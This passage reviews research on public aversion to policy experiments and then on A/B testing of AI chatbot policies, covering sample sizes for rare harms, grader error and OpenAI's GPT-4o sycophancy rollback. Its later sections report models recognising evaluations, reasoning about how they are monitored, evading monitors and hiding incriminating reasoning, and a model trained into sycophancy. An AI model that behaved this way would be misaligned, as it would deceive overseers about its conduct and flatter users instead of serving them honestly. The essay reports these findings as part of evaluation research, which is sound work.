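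Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2018) also planned to test whether it matters that people find out which arm they are in. They registered a plan to ask 1,000 regular Amazon customers about two ways of recommending products, a "good" one that favours the most highly rated items and a "bad" one that favours the most profitable. Some customers would read that Amazon had chosen one of these policies. Others would read that Amazon was running an experiment and had randomly assigned them to one, and a final group would read about the experiment without learning their arm. If people care only about how a company treats them, customers who get the profitable items should be equally annoyed whether Amazon chose the policy or assigned it at random. The researchers registered the plan before collecting data, so it contains no results, but the question is important for any company whose users might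 discover a test.

### How group averages can mislead

The 2019 studies by Meyer and colleagues compared the average ratings of separate groups. Dietvorst and colleagues explained the problem with this comparison using the example of an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. Suppose that 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. If everyone gets the same dessert, 30% object, whichever dessert it is. But 60% object to the experiment, even though none of them objects to experiments in general, because it might give them the dessert they can't eat.

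The size of this gap depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the same 30% could eat neither dessert, 30% would object to the experiment. If the two conditions were unrelated, 9% of people would have both, and 51% would object. So to tell whether people dislike the experiment itself, researchers need to know how each person judges both policies.

The same thing can happen with ratings from 1 to 5. Imagine two towns. In the first, half the people give A a 5 and B a 2, and the other half do the reverse. In the second, half the people give both policies a 4, and the other half give both a 3. Everyone in both towns gives the experiment a 3.

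| | Policy A | Policy B | Own worse policy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town, one half | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First town, other half | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **First town, average** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Second town, one half | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second town, other half | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Second town, average** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

A researcher who asks each person about only one option gets the same average ratings in both towns, 3.5 for each policy and 3 for the experiment. Both towns therefore show the A/B effect. But in the first town, everyone rates the experiment above the policy they like less, so nobody is averse to experiments in the strict sense. They may just give more weight to the risk of getting the bad policy than to the chance of getting the good one. In the second town, half of the people rate the experiment below both policies, so the worse arm can't be the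 reason.

### Reconstructing people's worse arm

To find out which town the real participants resembled, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) had to estimate how each participant would have rated the policy they never saw. They did this for the seven scenarios that Meyer and colleagues had set outside the hospital and the doctor's office, and reported the result in a letter to the journal that had published the original studies. The letter's title, *The minimum mean paradox*, refers to the difference between a person's lowest rating and the average rating.

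The critics first asked 99 people on Mechanical Turk to rate both policies in all seven scenarios. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.33, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The critics then used a computer to pair ratings from the original data so that the pairs had about this correlation. For example, a simulated person at the 20th percentile for policy A and the 60th for policy B gets the ratings at those percentiles among the real readers of each policy, perhaps a 3 for A and a 4 for B. The worse policy for this person is A. They made 10,000 pairs for each scenario and averaged the lower rating from each pair.

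The estimated average for the worse policy was 3.44, and the experiment's was 3.48, so people seemed to like the experiment about as much as the policy they liked less. Dietvorst and colleagues reported that the worse policy would average 3.40 if the correlation between ratings of the two policies were 0.2 and 3.51 if it were 0.5, because a higher correlation means that people who like one policy are more likely to like the other. At 0.5, the experiment's average is just below the worse policy's instead of just above it, but the difference is tiny either way.

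The A/B effect remained in the reanalysis, since the experiment's average rating was still lower than either policy's. The reanalysis also fits badly with Mislavsky's earlier finding that people judge corporate experiments near the expected value of their policies, because participants judged the experiments in these seven scenarios to be about as bad as the worse arm.

Meyer and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Sometimes people really are averse to experiments*. They had also seen a draft of the critics' blog post, and objected to its claim that the reanalysis fixed a problem in their analysis. In their view, the critics had "conducted an additional empirical exercise" and combined the new data with some of the old to reach a different conclusion. This description is fair, because Meyer and colleagues had defined the A/B effect as a comparison with the average policy and had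 measured it correctly. But the critics were right that this comparison can't support the more surprising claim in the 2019 paper's title.

### The hospital and the drugs

The critics did not collect new ratings for the two medical scenarios, but assumed the same correlation of 0.33. Under that assumption, people still rated the experiment below the worse policy. The critics blamed this result on how Meyer and colleagues had written the vignettes.

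In the hospital scenario, the director who runs the experiment thinks of both badges and posters but gives each patient only one. The vignette doesn't explain why he doesn't use both, so readers might conclude that he is letting patients die to save money on posters. The director who only hangs posters seems never to have thought of badges, so he isn't withholding anything. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested a version in which the director always thinks of both ideas but adopts only one, again without giving a reason. If people rated this director as badly as the experimenter, they would be objecting to the withheld measure rather than to the experiment.

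In the drug scenario, the critics objected both to the experimenting doctor's uncertainty and to the possibility that he was breaking the law by running a medical trial without oversight. They did not know whether such a trial would be illegal and assumed that most participants didn't know either, but a participant who merely suspected it was illegal would have a reason to object unrelated to either drug.

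Only the readers of the experiment learn that there is an alternative, and the critics accepted that this could matter. People might like the idea of extra vacation days for teachers until they realize that the teachers could have had a $2,000 bonus instead. But the critics doubted that this matters much, partly because the other seven scenarios also revealed the alternative only to readers of the experiment, and the reanalysis found no strict aversion in those scenarios. They also pointed out that a typical A/B test compares a new policy with the current one, which people already know about. This is true of the crisis message, since the chatbot's users have already seen the longer version. The vignettes usually compared two new policies, so they may be a poor guide to more typical tests.

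The complaint about the hospital is stronger. A director who knows of two cheap ways to prevent deadly infections should probably use both, and it is reasonable to think worse of him if he doesn't. The complaint about the drugs is weaker, because a doctor has a good reason not to prescribe both, and should be unsure which is better if nobody knows. Someone who rates the doctor lower for admitting this is making the mistake that Meyer and colleagues called the proxy illusion of knowledge. The doctor's uncertainty, which the critics saw as a flaw in the vignette, is also part of what defines an experiment.

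### Asking the same people about all three options

Heck and colleagues, a team that included Meyer and Chabris, asked each person about every option, which made simulated pairs unnecessary. The 1,955 participants in their five studies read on a single page that a leader could adopt policy A, adopt policy B, or run an A/B test and then give everyone the policy that worked better. The order of the options varied. Participants rated each option from 1 to 5 and then ranked the three. The researchers used both the critics' stricter test and their own. Three of the scenarios came from the seven in the reanalysis, and the other two were the hospital checklist and the walk-in clinic.

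| Scenario | Average of the policies | Own worse policy | A/B test | Rated the test below both policies | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Walk-in clinic | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 40% | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 46% | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 42% | 34% | 49% |
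| Autonomous vehicles | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 22% | 42% | 31% |

All five scenarios showed the A/B effect, and all except the car scenario showed experiment aversion in the strict sense. Across the five, 37% of participants rated the test below both policies. A smaller group, 24%, called the test inappropriate without calling either policy inappropriate. Even in the car scenario, 16% did so. If people objected to an experiment only when they objected to something in it, no one would answer this way.

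The critics' explanation still accounts for a good part of the A/B effect. In the hospital scenario, participants rated the test 0.66 points below the policies' average but only 0.30 below the worse policy, so a dislike of one arm could explain slightly more than half of the gap. It could explain a little under half for genetic testing and retirement plans, and only about a fifth for the two drugs, which participants could not tell apart.

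These shares are probably too high, because the strict test makes aversion hard to find. People don't rate things perfectly consistently, so someone who thinks the two drugs are equally good might rate one 4 and the other 3. The strict test would then treat the 3 as the rating of a worse arm. The lower of two ratings therefore tends to be too low by accident. The experiment gets only one rating, so its rating isn't biased downward in this way.

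Heck and colleagues did not know why the cars were different. One reason may be that people who liked one design did not necessarily like the other. The correlation between each person's two ratings can be calculated from the spread of the ratings, because the average of two ratings varies more from person to person when the two rise and fall together. It was about 0.85 for the drugs, 0.46 for retirement plans, 0.37 for genetic testing and 0.26 for the checklist, but only 0.16 for the cars. Many people therefore clearly liked one car design less than the other, as in the first of the two towns, and this lowered the average for the worse arm. But the test of the cars also had the highest rating of the five tests, which the disagreement about the designs does not explain.

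The same calculation supports the critics' method. In the three scenarios that both teams analysed, the correlations average 0.33, the same as the critics' estimate from their 99 raters, so something else must explain why the two teams reached different results on genetic testing and retirement. The original studies had only about 100 readers for each version, too few to reliably detect differences of the size that Heck and colleagues found with about 450 people per scenario. People also judge options differently when they see them together. For example, both car designs got lower average ratings (3.67 and 3.94) from people who read about both than from people who read about only one.

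Showing people all three options does not remove every flaw the critics saw in the medical vignettes, because the director still knows of two safety measures and gives each patient only one. However, a reader who sees the options side by side can work out that patients in a hospital with only badges also go without posters, which is close to the comparison the critics had asked for. The genetic testing and retirement plan scenarios are better evidence, because neither involves withholding a safety measure that could save lives, and both still showed strict aversion. They are also about a company and an employer, so the difference from *Critical Condition* can't simply be that people accept experiments by businesses and reject them in hospitals. The difference may arise because health and savings matter more to people than most of what companies test.

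Participants seemed less averse to the test when they ranked the options than when they rated them. Overall, 44% ranked the test worst and 37% ranked it best. Random answers would have put both figures at a third, so people leaned against testing only slightly. In the walk-in clinic scenario, 59% ranked the test best, although its average rating was below that of both drugs. The people who disliked the test must have marked it down by more than the others marked it up. Some answers were also careless, since 40% of people in this scenario rated the test below both policies but only 37% ranked it worst. Heck and colleagues checked whether the share of averse people was greater than zero, which is an easy standard to meet because careless answers alone would make a few people appear averse.

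About a quarter of participants in these scenarios clearly objected to comparing two policies they approved of, while more than a third thought the comparison was the best thing to do. Experiment aversion is therefore real, and some people object to an experiment without objecting to either arm, but it would be wrong to say that people in general do.

### Choosing the policies and presenting the test

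Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that an organization can make an objectionable experiment acceptable by leaving out the objectionable policies. In the Esade interview, Simonsohn recommended that a company survey users in advance if it doesn't trust its own intuition, and said that companies should not be afraid to tell users about their tests. He thought people would be "completely okay" with the tests as long as they don't harm anyone.

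Leaving out bad policies is sensible on either account, but a survey has to account for the dessert problem. Suppose that 10% of users find the longer crisis message overwhelming and another 10% find the shorter one cold. If the company asks separate groups about each message, it will find that 90% approve of each and may conclude that hardly anyone would mind a test, even though 20% of users dislike one of the two messages. The company should ask the same people about both messages and count those who object to either. It should then ask them about the test as well, because some users who have no objection to either message may still object to comparing them. Simonsohn's advice does not account for this last group, and telling users about the test would draw their attention to the comparison.

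Heck and colleagues put more weight on how an organization describes the test. They suggested presenting it as a better alternative to giving everyone an untested policy, and admitting that such a policy is often "a shot in the dark based on the highest-paid person's opinion". This might help people who assume that the company already knows what works. However, participants in these five studies already knew that the leader could have adopted either policy without a test, and that the test was meant to find the better one. In four of the five scenarios, they still rated the test below the policy they liked less. To help, a description would probably have to say outright that nobody knows which policy works, and the vignettes did not say this.

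## Whether the effect holds in other settings and whether explanation reduces it

Most participants in the American studies were workers on Mechanical Turk who read a short story about one decision-maker and gave a single rating. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Nina Mažar and her colleagues Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis changed several of these details and concluded that participants' reactions depend on them.

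The three researchers ran seven online studies. One exactly replicated a study by Meyer and colleagues and found the same aversion. The other six changed the wording, gave people more ways to respond, and added other recruitment platforms and several Western countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, none of the six found a general aversion to experiments. Elbæk said the American studies were "far too narrow for a generalised claim" and that wording can push people's attitudes in one direction. For example, people may react differently to a policy change described in the past tense than in the present tense.

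In a critical letter to the journal, *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) pointed out that participants in the six studies read long descriptions in the past tense and judged several hospitals instead of one doctor's decision, rating each hospital on six measures instead of one. Because Mažar's team changed all this at once, nobody can tell which change reduced the aversion. The cause may have been something uninteresting, such as participants getting bored and answering carelessly. Some of the six measures also still showed the aversion.

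The letter correctly says that the six studies can't explain why the aversion disappeared, but it understates how informative they are. A strong general dislike of experiments should persist despite a change of tense and a few extra questions, even if nobody knows which of these changes matters most. Aarhus University, however, overstated the result when it announced that the researchers had "refuted" the earlier finding, because the exact copy of the earlier study had reproduced it.

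Mažar's team added countries and platforms, but all seven of their studies were about medicine. Meyer and colleagues had covered nine areas, including pensions and cars, but only in the United States. Chlond and colleagues asked German participants to choose the morally most appropriate of three options: policy A, policy B or a test. Averaged over six scenarios, 28% chose the test, slightly fewer than the third expected from random answers. Reluctance to test policies is therefore probably not limited to Americans. However, someone who chose policy B may still have found the test acceptable, so these answers don't show aversion in the strict sense.

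One of the new measures, which may matter more than the others, asked participants how likely they would be to "choose to be treated" at a hospital that runs a trial. They were neither averse to the trial nor especially keen on it. Unlike asking whether a doctor acted appropriately, this question gives people a choice and makes them think about their own care. Someone may slightly disapprove of a hospital's trial and still go there because it is close and has good surgeons. This question is probably more useful to a company that wants to know whether a test would drive customers away.

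Randi Vogt and other members of Meyer's team also wrote to the journal, arguing that the effect does generalize and that it can be reduced. Mažar's team answered in May 2024 with a *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024), subtitled "What does it mean that a phenomenon generalizes?" The evidence supports the claim that aversion appears in many areas of life, but not that it appears regardless of how people are asked about it.

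### Clinicians, laypeople and the pandemic

The largest later study, *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,909 laypeople on Mechanical Turk and 2,149 clinicians at Geisinger between August 2020 and February 2021. Pragmatic trials compare treatments in ordinary care and with ordinary patients, instead of under controlled conditions. The survey took place during the first year of COVID-19, when trials of drugs and vaccines were in the news every day, and the researchers thought the pandemic might have made people more comfortable with such trials. It might also have shown people that experts don't always know what works, since nobody could have known the best treatment for a new disease.

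As in the 2020 studies by Heck and colleagues, each participant rated and ranked both policies and the test. The hospital checklist and blood-pressure drug scenarios dated from before the pandemic. Others involved COVID-19, such as two rules about who must wear a mask, or two protocols for "proning" (turning patients on ventilators onto their fronts). In the table, a positive d means experiment aversion in the strict sense.

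| Scenario | Laypeople (d) | Clinicians (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for inserting catheters | 0.25 | not asked |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 0.46 | not asked |
| COVID-19: mask rules | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19: checklist for inserting breathing tubes | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| COVID-19: proning | 0.17 | not asked |
| COVID-19: school reopening | 0.03 | not asked |
| COVID-19: steroid drugs | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.49 |
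| COVID-19: vaccines | 0.04 to 0.12 | −0.03 |

Publicity about trials does not seem to have reduced the aversion. The share of laypeople who rated the test below both policies was 41% for the checklist, up from 37% in 2019, and 44% for the blood-pressure drugs, up from 40%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. However, news coverage is a poor substitute for a proper explanation, and most of it was about trials of new drugs on volunteers rather than comparisons of two accepted practices in a hospital.

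The experiment was most popular in the vaccine scenario, where 65% of laypeople and 58% of clinicians ranked it the best of the three options. This fits the idea that people accept a test when they can see that nobody knows the answer, but they should have been just as unsure about masks, where the aversion was strongest. Vogt and colleagues suggested that people understood that a new drug or vaccine needs testing, but not that a rule about masks does. Researchers may have overlooked this too, or met the same resistance. Of the more than 4,000 trials related to COVID-19 registered worldwide by August 2021, only 41 tested measures other than drugs and vaccines. The scenarios also differed in other ways. For example, the vaccine trial counted cases of COVID-19, while the proning trial counted survivors, a more frightening measure.

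In schools, by contrast, laypeople did not rate the test below the policy they liked less, but this was because many of them disliked one of the two timetables. Timetable B was ranked best by 53%, compared with 17% for timetable A and 30% for the test. The average rating of the test was close to that of A. Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted this, since people seem to have objected to the possibility of getting A.

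Clinicians, unlike laypeople, were clearly averse to the test of steroid drugs. They may have felt that patients needed a decision immediately, or known enough about treating COVID-19 to have a favourite drug, though a favourite alone would not explain the aversion because the strict measure already allows for a preference between the two drugs. Most of the clinicians were nurses and only 15% were doctors, so the result is weak evidence about people who run trials for a living.

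Across all the groups and scenarios, 28% to 57% of participants rated the test below both policies, while 6% to 35% rated it above both. In every case, at least as many people rated it below both as above both. Even so, the average rating of the test was usually near the neutral midpoint. Political views explained only 1.5% of the differences between people, with conservatives slightly less averse than liberals, and education explained almost nothing.

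### Asking for consent and explaining the test

None of these scenarios mentioned consent, and the 2019 studies had not tested its effect. In separate work, Vogt and colleagues found that people viewed trials less negatively when told that patients would consent first, but that substantial numbers still objected. Their summary of this result doesn't give the size of the reduction. Missing consent evidently matters, but it can't be the whole reason for the aversion.

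Asking for consent also changes the experiment. If only willing patients take part, the result may not apply to a policy that a hospital would later impose on everyone. With the crisis message, asking a distressed person to join a study could itself affect whether they call the helpline. Consent can also be impractical, since a hospital can't easily ask each patient to agree to a poster on the wall.

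Explaining that nobody knows which policy is better might also reduce the aversion. Vogt and colleagues proposed teaching patients that doctors often have several options and no good evidence for choosing between them, and showing medical students how much treatment varies between doctors for no good reason. Both suggestions follow from the proxy illusion of knowledge, and the vaccine result gives them some support. But the study tested neither suggestion, and the vaccine result comes from comparing vaccines with masks, not from comparing people who were given an explanation with people who weren't. Many readers of the walk-in clinic scenario also object even though they can see that doctors disagree, so an explanation may not be enough.

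The wording of the question mattered beyond the refrigerator scenario. When Chlond and colleagues asked which option participants would want a decision-maker to choose, instead of which was most moral, average support for the test across the six scenarios rose from 28% to 44%. The researchers took this as a sign that officials can win support by stressing what an experiment would teach them. However, only the question differed between the two groups, and the study did not test whether a message about the benefits would change people's minds.

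People also seem to judge tests case by case. Each German participant read two of the six scenarios. When asked about morality, 57% rejected the test in both, but when asked what they wanted done, participants most often supported the test in one scenario and rejected it in the other. Support was higher in policy areas that participants considered less morally charged, but it did not clearly depend on how much they thought the policy would affect people. A company trying to predict objections should therefore consider the subject of the test as well as the size of its likely effects.

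Briscese and List (2024) tested explanations after the fact more directly in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*. They found that Americans strongly supported policy experiments, even after learning of disappointing results. But those results made people trust the institution that had run the experiment less and see it as less competent and less honest. Telling people why unexpected findings are valuable restored some of this trust. An institution that honestly reports a failed policy can therefore lose trust even if the public supports experiments, which gives it a reason to avoid testing or to keep the results quiet.

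### What officials expect of the public

Surveys that ask voters about policy experiments find much more support than the ratings of hospital directors would suggest. One is the German survey by Fischer and colleagues. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative survey of Dutch voters, which found strong support for experiments, especially among voters without a strong opinion about the policy in question. This difference makes sense, because a voter convinced that a policy works has little to gain from a test and may resent the delay.

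Politicians may underestimate this support. Dur's team also surveyed politicians and found that those who thought voters liked experiments tended to like experiments themselves. The team then told some of the politicians what voters had actually said. Politicians who had underestimated voters' support became more favourable to experiments than similar politicians who were not told. Those who had guessed correctly did not change their views. So expecting resistance can make a politician less favourable to experiments. The study measured what politicians said about experiments but did not track whether they went on to run more of them.

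*Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (Gopinathan, Elgersma et al., 2025) surveyed Norwegian government agencies in March 2023 about their experience with randomized trials of public policies. Agencies found it easier to introduce a policy everywhere, even when its effects were uncertain, than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it. The paper attributes this to the political concerns of policymakers, who want to show that they are acting and worry that the public will not accept randomization.

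The best example is a proposed trial of longer opening hours at Vinmonopolet, Norway's state-owned wine and spirits chain. In June 2020, the Norwegian parliament allowed the chain to stay open an extra hour on Saturdays. The public health institute wanted to introduce the longer hours in some districts before others, in random order, to learn what effect the change had. Vinmonopolet feared that customers in the districts that had to wait would be annoyed, and that its reputation and sales would suffer.

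The institute's researchers held several meetings with the company and offered it five ways to introduce the change, with the pros and cons of each. They agreed on a random order in three phases, but left out the major cities. Vinmonopolet later said that it had accepted partly because the researchers had understood its concerns, and partly because the plan was practical and easy to explain to customers. The company's management and unions also supported it. A trial without the major cities can't show directly what longer hours do there. But the agreement suggests that an organization's worries about its customers can be negotiable, and reaching it didn't require persuading the whole public that experiments are good.

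In other Norwegian cases, people objected instead to withholding something they considered beneficial, which is easier to understand than objecting to a comparison of two acceptable policies. A programme of home visits by nurses met resistance because the young pregnant women in the control group would not get any visits. In a trial of small-group maths teaching, parents worried that children without the extra teaching would lose motivation. The agencies also faced obstacles unrelated to public opinion, including high costs, a shortage of schools or offices to randomize, and laws on equal treatment.

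The survey is weak evidence about what the public thinks, because officials described what they and their political superiors feared, and the researchers did not ask the public. Those fears can stop an experiment even if they are inaccurate. Gopinathan and colleagues cited the American studies as a sign that the fears may be justified, but noted that critics doubt whether those results apply elsewhere.

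### Tests of AI systems

No researchers seem to have asked people directly, in a published study, whether a company may run an A/B test on the users of a chatbot or similar AI system. The closest evidence comes from the self-driving car scenario, where the American studies found the A/B effect but no strict aversion.

In the German study by Chlond and colleagues, 21% of participants called the car test the morally best option, while 57% chose one of the two designs and 21% chose the other. Only about 65 people answered this question, so the true support for the test could be anywhere between 11% and 31%. The answers still fit the American finding that many people have a favourite design. Something similar might happen if an AI company tested a strict refusal rule against a lenient one. Users who think the strict rule is obviously safer would see the test as exposing half of the users to danger,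 while those who find it patronizing would think the test wrongs the half who get the strict rule.

For more trivial changes, Dietvorst and colleagues' research on low-stakes corporate experiments is probably a better guide. If a company tests two layouts, or answers of two different lengths, and users find both acceptable, most will probably accept the test too. The crisis message concerns people in danger whom the company is supposed to help, so it is closer to the genetic reports and pension plans, where people did show strict aversion, or even to the hospital checklist.

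It is harder to guess how much people think AI companies know. Users might think chatbots obviously need testing, as they thought the new COVID-19 vaccines did. Or they might assume that the company already knows which message works, and see a test as incompetence or an excuse. Researchers could find out by telling a random half of survey participants that the company doesn't know which crisis message is better. They should also ask participants whether they would keep using the chatbot, since the hospital studies suggest that people may disapprove of a test without wanting to go elsewhere.

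## What a live test shows about an AI policy and what it misses

AI companies test a model on thousands of messages before releasing it, so users who assume that the company knows how it behaves are partly right. Most of this knowledge comes from offline evaluations, in which a model responds to a fixed set of messages and people or other models grade the answers. Two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the usual test messages can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Simulations* that most safety evaluations of mental health chatbots use small sets of simulated conversations, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble real ones.

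Better test messages would not solve the whole problem, because a fixed message can't show how a user would react to the AI's answer. Clinicians can judge whether the longer or the shorter crisis message is clearer, but they can't tell from the text how many people in distress will open the helpline link. Some effects also take weeks to develop. An offline evaluation can catch a reply that encourages a user to prefer the chatbot to her friends, but it can't show whether she gradually stops seeing them.

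Models can also often recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of conversation transcripts came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each type of traditional evaluation. Most of the tests were recognizable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 considered how somebody might grade or monitor it in 62% of its private reasoning, compared with 0.12% in real use.

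A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently with users. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a safety report that accompanies the model), quoted by the forum writer Ivanov, the outside tester Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in an early version. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not consider the result strong evidence. An A/B test on live users largely avoids this problem, since people send the same requests whether or not a test is running.

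Testing before release can also miss ordinary faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. The company found no problem in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on April 16, 2026. While investigating users' complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on April 20.

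Two changes in March had also made the tool worse, for different users and at different times. Anthropic could not easily distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in feedback. Random assignment makes this easier because normal variation affects both arms equally. But experiments can also interfere with each other. One of the March changes contained a bug that made Claude forgetful, and two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment on message queues, made the bug hard to reproduce.

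### How many conversations it takes to detect a rare harm

Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and that policy B would halve this rate. The usual formula for the number of conversations that each arm of an A/B test must contain is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the rates of harm under policies A and B. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the policies were equally harmful, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the improvement if B halves the harm. The top of the fraction reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom reflects how far apart the two rates are. With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.00005, the fraction is about 60,000. Multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives about 470,000 conversations per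 arm.

A test of that size should produce about 47 dangerous answers under A and 24 under B. The company needs about that many to detect the difference however rare the harm is, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations. Small improvements take even more conversations to detect.

| Rate of harm under policy A | Effect of policy B | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
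| 1 in 100 | Halves it | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Halves it | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Halves it | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Cuts it by a tenth | 15 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Halves it | 4.7 million |

Rates like these are realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 1 violation in 2,100 outputs. A live test would need about 100,000 outputs per arm to detect a halving of the violation rate.

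The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but one person may have many of them. A user with delusions might have ten bad conversations in a week while most people have none. Ten conversations with her provide less information than ten with different people, so the company has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per user and r is the correlation between conversations by the same user. For a rare harm, r is roughly the chance that another of a user's conversations goes wrong if one does. If each user has ten conversations and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9 and each arm needs about 890,000 conversations. If r is 1, a user's ten conversations provide only as much information as one, and each arm needs 4.7 million.

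The company also has to find the dangerous answers. Nobody can read a million conversations, so companies use automated graders, which make mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a grader catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, then in a million conversations under policy A, it might flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Under policy B, which halves the number of dangerous conversations, it would flag 45 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones. The total number of flags would fall by only 4%, and detecting so small a change takes about 8.3 million conversations per arm.

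A grader's instructions can make this worse. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The company recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". People can check the flagged conversations, but they don't always agree either. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

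The crisis message is easier to test because the company can ignore conversations in which the message never appears. Suppose it appears in 1 of every 500 conversations, and all the harm occurs in those. The rate of harm among them is then 1 in 20, and about 900 conversations per arm are enough to detect a halving of that rate. The company still needs about 900,000 conversations to collect these 1,800, so the test takes about as long as before, but 1,800 is few enough for people to read.

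A staged rollout often starts with far fewer conversations, so it can catch large failures but misses small ones. If the company releases a policy to 10,000 conversations and the rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, it should expect one dangerous answer, and there is a 37% chance (0.9999 to the power of 10,000) that it sees none. It would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the new policy doubled the harm, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none in the first 10,000, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence about a harm this rare. But if a fault in the update raised the rate to 1 in 100, about 100 cases would appear in the first 10,000 conversations, and the company could stop the rollout.

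### What OpenAI's live tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both offline evaluations and measurements from A/B tests. The company warned that the live measurements had "wide error bars" because the harms were very rare and the tests fairly small. The two methods sometimes disagreed. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on offline conversations about emotional reliance but better with live users, a result with high statistical confidence. The offline conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models. Both results could be right if the model improved in ordinary conversations but got worse in extreme ones.

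A disagreement between offline and live tests matters more when the live result is weak. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on offline tests about self-harm. In its safety report, quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI wrote that it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments, and it promised to investigate the disparity after launch. Unless those experiments were very large, they could have missed a considerable increase. With 250,000 conversations per arm, a test would have only about an even chance of detecting a rise in harm from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, or the reverse.

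OpenAI continues to measure harms after launch, when there are many more conversations to study. But if everyone has the new model by then, the company can only compare before and after, unless it has kept a holdout group on the old model. Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that check all of the model's tool use for misbehaviour, partly by reading its private reasoning. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when researchers told it to try, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. A low number of alarms is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

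### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic had done well in an A/B test. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback and of the model's memory of earlier conversations. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. One of the changes added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

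The company then ran offline evaluations of the new model. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's written rules for its models discourage it. In the A/B test, a small number of users got the new model. They seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used ChatGPT.

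OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some testers said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. The evaluations and the A/B test were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users had responded well. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

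The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day, which left little time to notice a problem before then. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

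The New York Times later gave a less flattering account, which The Decoder summarized. A version that the company called "HH" did best in the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI had written that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, the testers had doubts and the company gave more weight to the numbers.

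A larger A/B test would have given OpenAI the same misleading result with more confidence, because the company used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it. Such training should increase those ratings whether the answers become more useful or just more flattering, so the test partly confirmed that the training had worked. Random assignment can establish that the policy caused the difference between the arms, but not that the difference is an improvement.

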